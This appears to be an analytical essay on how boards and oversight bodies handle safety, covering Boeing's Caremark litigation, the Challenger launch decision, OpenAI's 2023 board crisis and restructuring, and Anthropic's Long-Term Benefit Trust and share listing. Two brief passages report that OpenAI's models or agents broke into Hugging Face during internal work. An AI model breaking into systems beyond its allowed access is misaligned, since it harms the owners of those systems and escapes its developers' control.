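After the crashes, Boeing's stockholders asked what the board had done to learn about safety. Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. It is part of the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its reports.

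Plaintiffs rarely win such claims, mainly because they must show bad faith. Judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Mondaq (2021) reports similar wording in the Boeing ruling. A board with a poor reporting system has usually made some attempt to set one up, and directors who misread a warning have not consciously ignored it. Courts also apply the duty more readily to lawbreaking than to business risks. In 2009, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, including the claim that they had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages.

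*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat more promising. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder's suit to proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, as Sidley explains in *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*. Having managers who deal with inspectors and follow hygiene rules does not fulfil the directors' own duty if nothing requires those managers to tell the board about problems.

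In September 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. According to the complaint, no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and management had no standing instruction to report on it. The court found that the plaintiffs had adequately pleaded both that the board had set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the first crash and the second (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021).

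*Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (Weil, 2021) notes that the court was willing to infer that evidence in the board's favour did not exist if it was missing from the documents Boeing handed over. This gives directors a strong reason to put safety on the agenda and record that they discussed it, but less reason to discuss it well, and a company could respond just by keeping better minutes.

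The ruling let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. It did not hold anyone liable. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Stockholders in such a suit act on the company's behalf to recover its losses from the directors' neglect, so the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

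### Challenger and the reviews it passed

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with regulations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made a similar observation about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA managers had mostly followed their rules, and that their compliance needed explaining.

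Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded the rings during flight, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they investigated, calculated how much erosion the seal could tolerate and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis, and they gradually came to expect more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers had changed their idea of what was normal, using methods their profession approved of, and were not hiding a known danger.

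The formal reviews did not interrupt this process. Before every flight, the contractor's engineers presented their findings to increasingly senior panels. The panels could question the analysis, but they depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious, and the presentations were shorter for the more senior panels. In 1985, after worse damage to a seal, NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it before each later flight. Managers could keep flying without breaking a rule as long as each waiver had a signature and a technical justification.

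On the evening before the launch, the forecast was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete and partly inconsistent because gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, a reversal of the usual burden of proof in reviews. The senior officials who gave final approval never learned of the engineers' objections.

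The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed the managers more. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, later objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured the role of power. He argued that the engineers recognised the danger and that people with authority over them decided to launch anyway.

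Good evidence supports this objection. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill people. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. That is a large gap for two groups supposed to share one idea of acceptable risk. Vaughan would reply that the same engineers, including Boisjoly, had gone along with earlier flights despite the erosion, so their sudden objection looked weak to managers who had heard years of reassurance.

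The two explanations can both be true, since years of accepted damage could have weakened the engineers' case before managers used their authority to reject it. But they call for different remedies. Engineers who see a danger but cannot stop a launch need a veto. A veto would help little if the engineers had come to regard the danger as normal, and they would then need reviewers who had not taken part in the earlier decisions.

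Vaughan's theory is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every complex machine has faults that its engineers tolerate, and most of those faults never cause a disaster. But the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supported her account. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

### What went with checks that held

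The importance of a risk officer's rank has the best statistical support. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished a strong bank from a weak one. But in 2009, fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Keys and colleagues, who found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders that gave their risk manager a larger share of top executives' pay.

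Promoting a risk officer may achieve little alone. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined parts of the index separately, higher relative pay for the risk officer was associated with higher profits during the crisis, while an experienced, active board committee was associated with fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. But when they compared each bank with itself over time, neither factor alone predicted changes in tail risk. A senior risk officer and a competent committee probably need each other, because the officer has information and the committee can act on it.

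The case for a separate reporting line rests mostly on failures. Boeing's authorised representatives answered to Boeing. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of safety and quality reported to the director whose staff developed the hardware, and nobody invited a safety representative to the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch. After Columbia, investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would decide all waivers, giving reviewers control over exceptions. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Formal independence is still not enough. The FAA's specialists were independent of Boeing, but their own managers overruled them.

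The evidence is thinnest for the principle that a reviewer's pay should not depend on output, though the principle seems obvious. Traders with large bonuses have good reason to exploit gaps in risk controls, and a risk officer with the same bonus would have less reason to close them. Ellul and Yerramilli did not test this directly. Their measure of the risk officer's pay leaves out stock and options, and they use it as a sign of the officer's status. They also found no link between tail risk and how strongly a chief executive's pay depended on the share price or its volatility. Separating pay from output is a sensible precaution, but there is little reason to expect it to make a weak check strong.

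In each of these failures, no one had a duty to act on warnings. JPMorgan's limits triggered hundreds of alerts, but none of them forced anyone to sell. No rule required Boeing to disclose its simulator result, and NASA's managers did not think they had to tell their superiors about an objection they considered settled.

Even a small omission from a report can be dangerous. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would disable the system. According to the House committee, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of those switches, and the next crew flew without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with the fault. A useful reporting duty therefore has to specify what someone must report, to whom, and what must stop until the recipient answers.

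### Where AI companies differ

AI companies have much less experience to learn from. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare 72 banks over 16 years using daily share prices, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they have had few serious accidents. When a safety officer and an executive at one of these companies disagree, neither can cite a long record of losses or of safe use. Arguments like the one on the eve of the Challenger launch, when engineers had a serious concern but weak data, could be common at AI companies.

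AI models can also cause harm earlier than aircraft can, before they are released. An airliner cannot harm passengers until somebody flies it, so certifying it before it enters service is early enough to prevent a crash. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal work, before any release. An AI company that copied aviation and concentrated its checks on the finished product would have missed this.

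Boeing needed the FAA's approval before airlines could carry passengers in the MAX, whereas AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model. Their staff therefore mostly avoid the conflict of interest faced by Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but only because there is no outside authority for them to represent. If governments start to approve models, they will probably face the same difficulty as the FAA, because the people who understand a new model best work for the company that built it.

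The duty of oversight may also have less force at AI companies. A court could easily regard the safety of a company's models as mission critical, as courts have with the safety of ice cream and aircraft. But the duty works best where directors have neglected a legal requirement, and detailed rules don't cover many decisions about AI training. It also depends on stockholders being willing to sue over harm to the company. The MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, which gave its stockholders a reason to sue. An AI model could seriously harm outsiders while its developer's shares continued to rise.

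## A board that can dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI since 2023

Unlike the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch but had no power to stop it, OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, and they did so on 17 November 2023. He was back in his job within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

### The board's legal position

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 its directors decided that donations would not be enough and moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary, which could take money from investors. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these investors had little say, because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, chose its own members and apparently had no obligation except to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AI that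 benefits humanity. Each investor received a written warning that they could lose their whole investment and would be wise to regard it "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members on the morning of the dismissal. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three did not: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Only directors could elect or remove directors, so four of them could remove the other two without the consent of investors, staff or a court.

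### Five days in November 2023

Around noon on Friday 17 November, Altman learned in a video call with every director except Brockman that he was no longer chief executive or a director. Microsoft had found out moments before. It had committed up to $13 billion to the business and, by Fried and Reiter's account, held 49% of it. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. According to one report, the board had already removed him as a director.

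Over the weekend, Microsoft, OpenAI's senior managers and investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it promised jobs to OpenAI's other employees.

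On Monday, 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board gave in on Wednesday. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the other directors left, and Microsoft got the right to send an observer to board meetings.

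The directors won some concessions. Altman had to accept an investigation into the affair, and he did not return to the board until March 2024.

### What the directors knew, and what they had not been told

Few people dispute that sequence of events. The participants disagree about why the board acted and whether it had good reason to.

Toner gave the fullest version of the directors' case in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes misled it. According to her, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned the company's start-up investment fund. If her account of the ChatGPT release is right, the board could not have reviewed it beforehand.

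Much of the evidence against Altman came from his own senior colleagues. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memorandum about Altman's conduct because the independent directors asked for one, and that much of the material came from Murati. He had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He admitted that some of it was second-hand and that he had not checked it with the people concerned. He thought the board had been inexperienced and had rushed. The directors had therefore received a good deal of information from executives, but they acted before anyone had properly tested it.

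The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the company's main partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

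OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it had an interest in putting the affair behind them. The criticism of the process is still convincing, since Sutskever, who took part, says much the same. The finding about safety needs more care, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either, even if no particular product has alarmed them. Fried and Reiter, who rely on press reports, think that Altman's haste and lack of openness in selling products probably contributed to his dismissal, though they add that the directors might simply have disliked him. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. This evidence is not enough to support the popular story that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous technology.

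### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor.

Most employees held shares they had few chances to sell, and Thrive was about to buy some of those shares. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times its $29 billion valuation a year earlier. While Altman was out, some investors were withdrawing from such purchases and considering whether to value the company's shares at zero.

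Employees who resign in protest normally have to find another job, but Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's staff could expect to keep doing similar work with the same colleagues. The offer also made staying risky, because anyone who remained after most of the others had left would own shares in an almost empty company. Each person who signed the letter therefore gave the rest more reason to sign.

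OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Much of Microsoft's investment is thought to have consisted of credits for its cloud computing service, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. Microsoft did not publicly threaten to cut off access, and on the day of the dismissal it reaffirmed its commitment to the partnership. But directors who wanted to resist Microsoft had to consider that it could stop OpenAI's work.

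The board made its position worse by failing to explain itself. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not check. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. Protecting her was reasonable, but it left them with almost nothing to say, and she then signed the letter against them. A board that relies on confidential evidence needs to work out in advance what it can say without exposing the source.

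Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He and the other directors had spent weeks gathering information about Altman but seem to have known much less about the people who would have to accept their decision.

### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, builds a general theory from the leverage of OpenAI's staff and Microsoft. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and describes how publicly traded companies gradually give up their social commitments. For example, if a bidder offers to buy a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting more, each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the matter, feels little responsibility for the result and sells. Managers who fear such a bid may start polluting first, to keep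 the share price up and their jobs safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted the usual remedy of taking power away from shareholders. According to the chapter, they then gave a strong interest in profit to employees and suppliers with large shareholdings, who are harder to resist because the company cannot operate without them. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and suggests that OpenAI had protected its board against the wrong group.

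This helps explain how a board with no duty to make money could lose a fight over its chief executive so quickly. But the chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI, and the evidence fits other motives too. If money drove the revolt, employees with more valuable shares should have been more willing to sign. Nobody has published figures that would show this, and since 91% of the staff signed, there are few non-signers to compare them with.

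An employee who cared only about safety could also have signed. By Monday, it looked as if nearly everyone might leave for Microsoft. The nonprofit would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while the same researchers built the same technology for an employer without a nonprofit board. Employees therefore had reason to want Altman back whether they cared about OpenAI's mission or the value of its shares.

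WilmerHale's findings support the view that the board acted badly, but it doesn't follow that the staff were right to reverse its decision. The remedy for a hasty decision is a proper inquiry, and OpenAI reinstated Altman before the inquiry began. Most of the employees and investors who insisted on his return had seen no more of the evidence about his candour than the public had, and many stood to lose money if he stayed away. Reinstating him may still have been the least damaging choice left by then, but that is weak evidence that the directors were wrong to distrust him.

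Fried and Reiter blame the structure itself. They argue that directors who don't answer to investors can harm both the investors and the mission. On that view, the staff and Microsoft rescued OpenAI from its board.

The superstakeholder argument is strongest as an explanation of why the directors could not hold out. Their silence probably better explains why so many people turned against them within three days. The evidence that shares were the main reason would be much stronger if the directors had published a convincing case and the staff had still revolted.

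The chapter considers two ways to weaken superstakeholders. A company could grant employees extra shares only if it meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and share awards typically pay out after about three years, while some harms could take much longer to appear. The company could instead pay staff in cash borrowed from investors who accept a lower return to support a social goal, but few investors would lend on those terms. The chapter concludes that people who think AI is seriously dangerous should not rely on private arrangements to control it.

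### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival AI company, sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a nonprofit that they then turned into a business. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and dismiss both men (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, which he accused of helping them, to give up as much as $180 billion.

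The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and dealt largely with OpenAI's early years and the founders' falling-out, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever's pre-trial testimony was probably the most useful information about November 2023 to come out of the case. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding. Musk said he would appeal.

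The three-year time limit settled the case, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders have few other ways to raise that question in court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, and that Delaware does not give donors this right.

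### The structure since October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business and keep a large shareholding. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its subsidiary, which capped investors' profits, with an ordinary for-profit company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had authority over the nonprofit's assets and were already examining the plans. After talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

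OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC with no cap on profits. The Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, so these percentages have probably changed.

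The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of share, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors, regardless of how much of the company it owns. It can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. In October 2025, if votes followed ownership, the other investors and employees could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft, because they held 47 of the 74 percentage points outside the Foundation. If shareholders did remove directors, the Foundation could choose whoever it wanted to fill the empty seats.

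The company's charter also changed what directors may consider. On safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not the interests of stockholders or anyone else. On other matters, they balance those interests as in any public benefit corporation. When Kwon told the old board that it had a duty to keep the company alive, he was appealing to a general idea of what directors owe a company. A director who faced the same objection over a safety decision today could cite the charter's requirement to consider only the mission.

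Much then depends on whether a decision counts as a safety matter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) settles this for anything decided by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it is less clear whether dismissing a chief executive counts. According to WilmerHale, the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, so directors who repeated the decision for the same reasons might also have to weigh stockholders' losses. They would probably still win in court, because the law on balancing these interests is lenient, but they would find it harder to justify the decision to employees and investors.

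### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for written commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Her conditions included several of the powers described above, among them the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the rule on safety decisions.

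Under California's agreement, senior people from the company must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, the loss of its sole right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense.

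Attorneys general have an advantage over the 2023 board because OpenAI's employees cannot threaten to leave them. But the 21 days' notice requirement covers only changes to the company's structure, not the dismissal of a chief executive or the start of a dangerous training run. California's agreement also rests on information that OpenAI supplied and declared accurate. Fried and Reiter think that both attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation failed to remove directors who acted against the mission, but first they would have to learn what those directors had done.

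### How independent the Foundation is

The Foundation has strong legal powers over OpenAI Group, but mostly the same people run both. In late 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

If the company's board approved a release that the Foundation should have considered reckless, seven of the eight people deciding whether to remove the directors would be those same directors. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports his criticism, but the nonprofit's board had tried to exert control in November 2023.

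OpenAI said it shared directors between the boards to avoid fragmented governance. This has some merit, because a director who sits on both boards hears management's reports directly, whereas a separate Foundation board might hear only what the company chose to pass on. The agreements are meant to give Kolter the same information without giving him a vote on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. He would still miss anything management kept from the whole board, as Toner said happened with ChatGPT.

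The attorneys general also required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026. California's text specifies a "current" director, which suggests that an existing member had to give up a seat at the company. Two such directors on a board of eight would still be easy to outvote, but they could ask awkward questions, record their objections, and review the company board's decisions without having taken part in them.

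Other ties are less visible. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The Foundation can use the company's staff and technology free of charge, and has the final say if the two disagree about what it needs. This gives the Foundation expertise it could not easily buy, but it also means relying on employees whose careers and shares depend on the company. The Foundation also has more to give away when the company's share price rises.

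Nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as the new system's "most significant test yet". Most of the Foundation's directors had to oversee the response of a company that they also directed.

### New directors and a planned share listing

In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two bankers as directors, David Vélez of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that they joined its "boards", in the plural, so the overlap between the boards' members seems to have continued. Vince was to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. That should strengthen financial oversight, but neither man is known for work on AI safety.

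OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share listing in June. It said it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). By July, press estimates of the listing date ranged from late 2026 to 2027.

If OpenAI went public, the stake needed to sue over directors' balancing decisions would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million, based on the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The charter's rule on safety decisions should protect directors who put the mission first, but stockholders could still argue that a costly decision had nothing to do with safety.

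A takeover of the kind Hart and Zingales worried about would remain difficult, because a bidder who bought every ordinary share still could not appoint a director. Employees would be in a different position from 2023. If the board dismissed a popular chief executive, those who had already sold their shares would lose less, but those who had kept them would see the share price fall within minutes.

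Two of OpenAI's computing suppliers, Amazon (cloud services) and Nvidia (chips), invested in its March 2026 funding round, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. OpenAI now has more suppliers, so none has as much power over it as Microsoft had in 2023. But if the board again dismissed a chief executive whom investors trusted, more of the companies OpenAI depends on would have money at stake.

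## Who chooses the directors: Anthropic's trust and founder-controlled companies

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI and, like OpenAI, wanted to stop investors from controlling a company with a public mission. But OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, whereas a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), now elects most of Anthropic's board.

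### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original 2023 design. Five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, would control a special class of stock, Class T, and use it to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic aimed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The number of directors they elect rose as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and is now four of seven.

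Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so shareholders cannot simply vote out a trustee whose decisions cost them money. But the other trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague, which leaves a lone dissenter in a weak position.

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's certificate of incorporation from shortly before it listed its shares. Earlier versions of Anthropic's scaling policy also required the board to consult the trust before changing it. Advance notice gives the trustees time to react but no veto, so they would have to act through the directors they elect. Neither example involves training a model or using it internally, and the trustees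 would have to hear about those decisions some other way.

The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would need four directors willing to dismiss him, and might have to replace some of the directors it appointed to get them. OpenAI's directors needed only one meeting to dismiss their chief executive in 2023. Having to act through directors makes a hasty dismissal less likely, but it also gives a chief executive more warning.

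The trust has a majority on the board only when all of its seats are full. Jay Kreps resigned from one of them in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. loops found that the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Amodei therefore had the tie-breaking vote on most matters, though presumably not on his own dismissal, for at least four months while Anthropic prepared the largest initial share sale on record. The trustees could have changed this at any time by appointing a fourth director.

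The three directors the trust had chosen were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All three have run large organisations or worked near the top of them, but none is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

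The trust's membership has changed in a similar way. Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, were AI safety experts. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left because of a potential conflict of interest. Neither had been replaced by the end of May 2024, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has since also left. Anthropic announced his departure when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. Trustees without technical knowledge can still choose good directors, but they are less likely to notice if a director has misunderstood the evidence about a model.

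The rule against financial interests covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. Hastings holds 9,410 share units, worth about $780,000 at the price Anthropic sold its shares for. A charitable fund he established also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any profit on the fund's shares would go to charity, but Hastings might still want the profit to be large.

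### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling them at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended in November, divides the company's common stock into five classes. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

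| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's control |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
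| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits, so the founders' power over general matters does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Selling their ordinary shares would not reduce the 50.1%.

The members of Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the single Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore control it. If the other three disagree, they cannot vote their portion of the 50.1% separately. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, so the seven have about 61% when they all agree.

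In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot decide a stockholder vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote". Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders now hold a majority of the votes for all three seats that the trust does not fill, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own.

Investors have gained one right that the founders cannot outvote. Since the listing, they have needed only $2 million worth of shares to sue Anthropic's directors over their balancing decisions. While the company was unlisted, they needed a 2% stake, which was worth about $22 billion at the offering price. Investors who sued would probably want the directors to pay more attention to profit.

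The founders' arrangement is meant to last only while they are alive and keep an interest in the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so a hostile bidder who bought the shares would have to wait to replace the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage.

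Until then, the trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. A member of management will therefore help oversee how the board works, though the trust still elects its own four directors.

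### Who can overrule the trust

The Class F share does not let the founders elect the trust's directors. It is less clear whether anyone can take away the trust's power to elect them, because published accounts of the arrangement differ.

Under the trust's original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the supermajority required would grow over time. Lawyers who helped design the trust described this arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, call the stockholders' power a "kill switch" and note that its full details were not public.

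In October, loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority vote of several classes of shares. So loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Three weeks later, after reading the full registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

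The cover page of the registration statement does not settle the matter. It describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove its directors, which implies exceptions, but does not list them. It also mentions that the employees' Class E stock carries votes on "certain limited matters". These could include the trust's powers, which would fit Mowshowitz's reading.

These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, since they cover different documents and Anthropic reorganised its shares for the listing. Mowshowitz's is probably the best guide to who can overrule the trust now, because it is the most recent and the only one based on the complete filing. But it is one commentator's summary, and establishing what proportion of employees must agree would require the filing's own wording.

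If Mowshowitz is right, the change matters a great deal. Under the 2023 design, stockholders could overrule the trust, which Anthropic had created to resist them. That power would now belong to the company's leaders and staff, whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to oversee. Anthropic's employees could help to overturn the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to reverse a board decision.

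Employees might not vote out of financial self-interest. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But employees also own large stakes and could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If the trust's directors stopped a profitable model because of a danger most employees did not believe in, employees could oppose them out of conviction, self-interest or both.

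### The risk of doing too much

Whether an override is a flaw or a safeguard depends partly on how well the trustees would use their power without one. Fried and Reiter doubt that the trustees would use it well, and call such people "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning that they can override investors for the sake of a mission but answer only to themselves.

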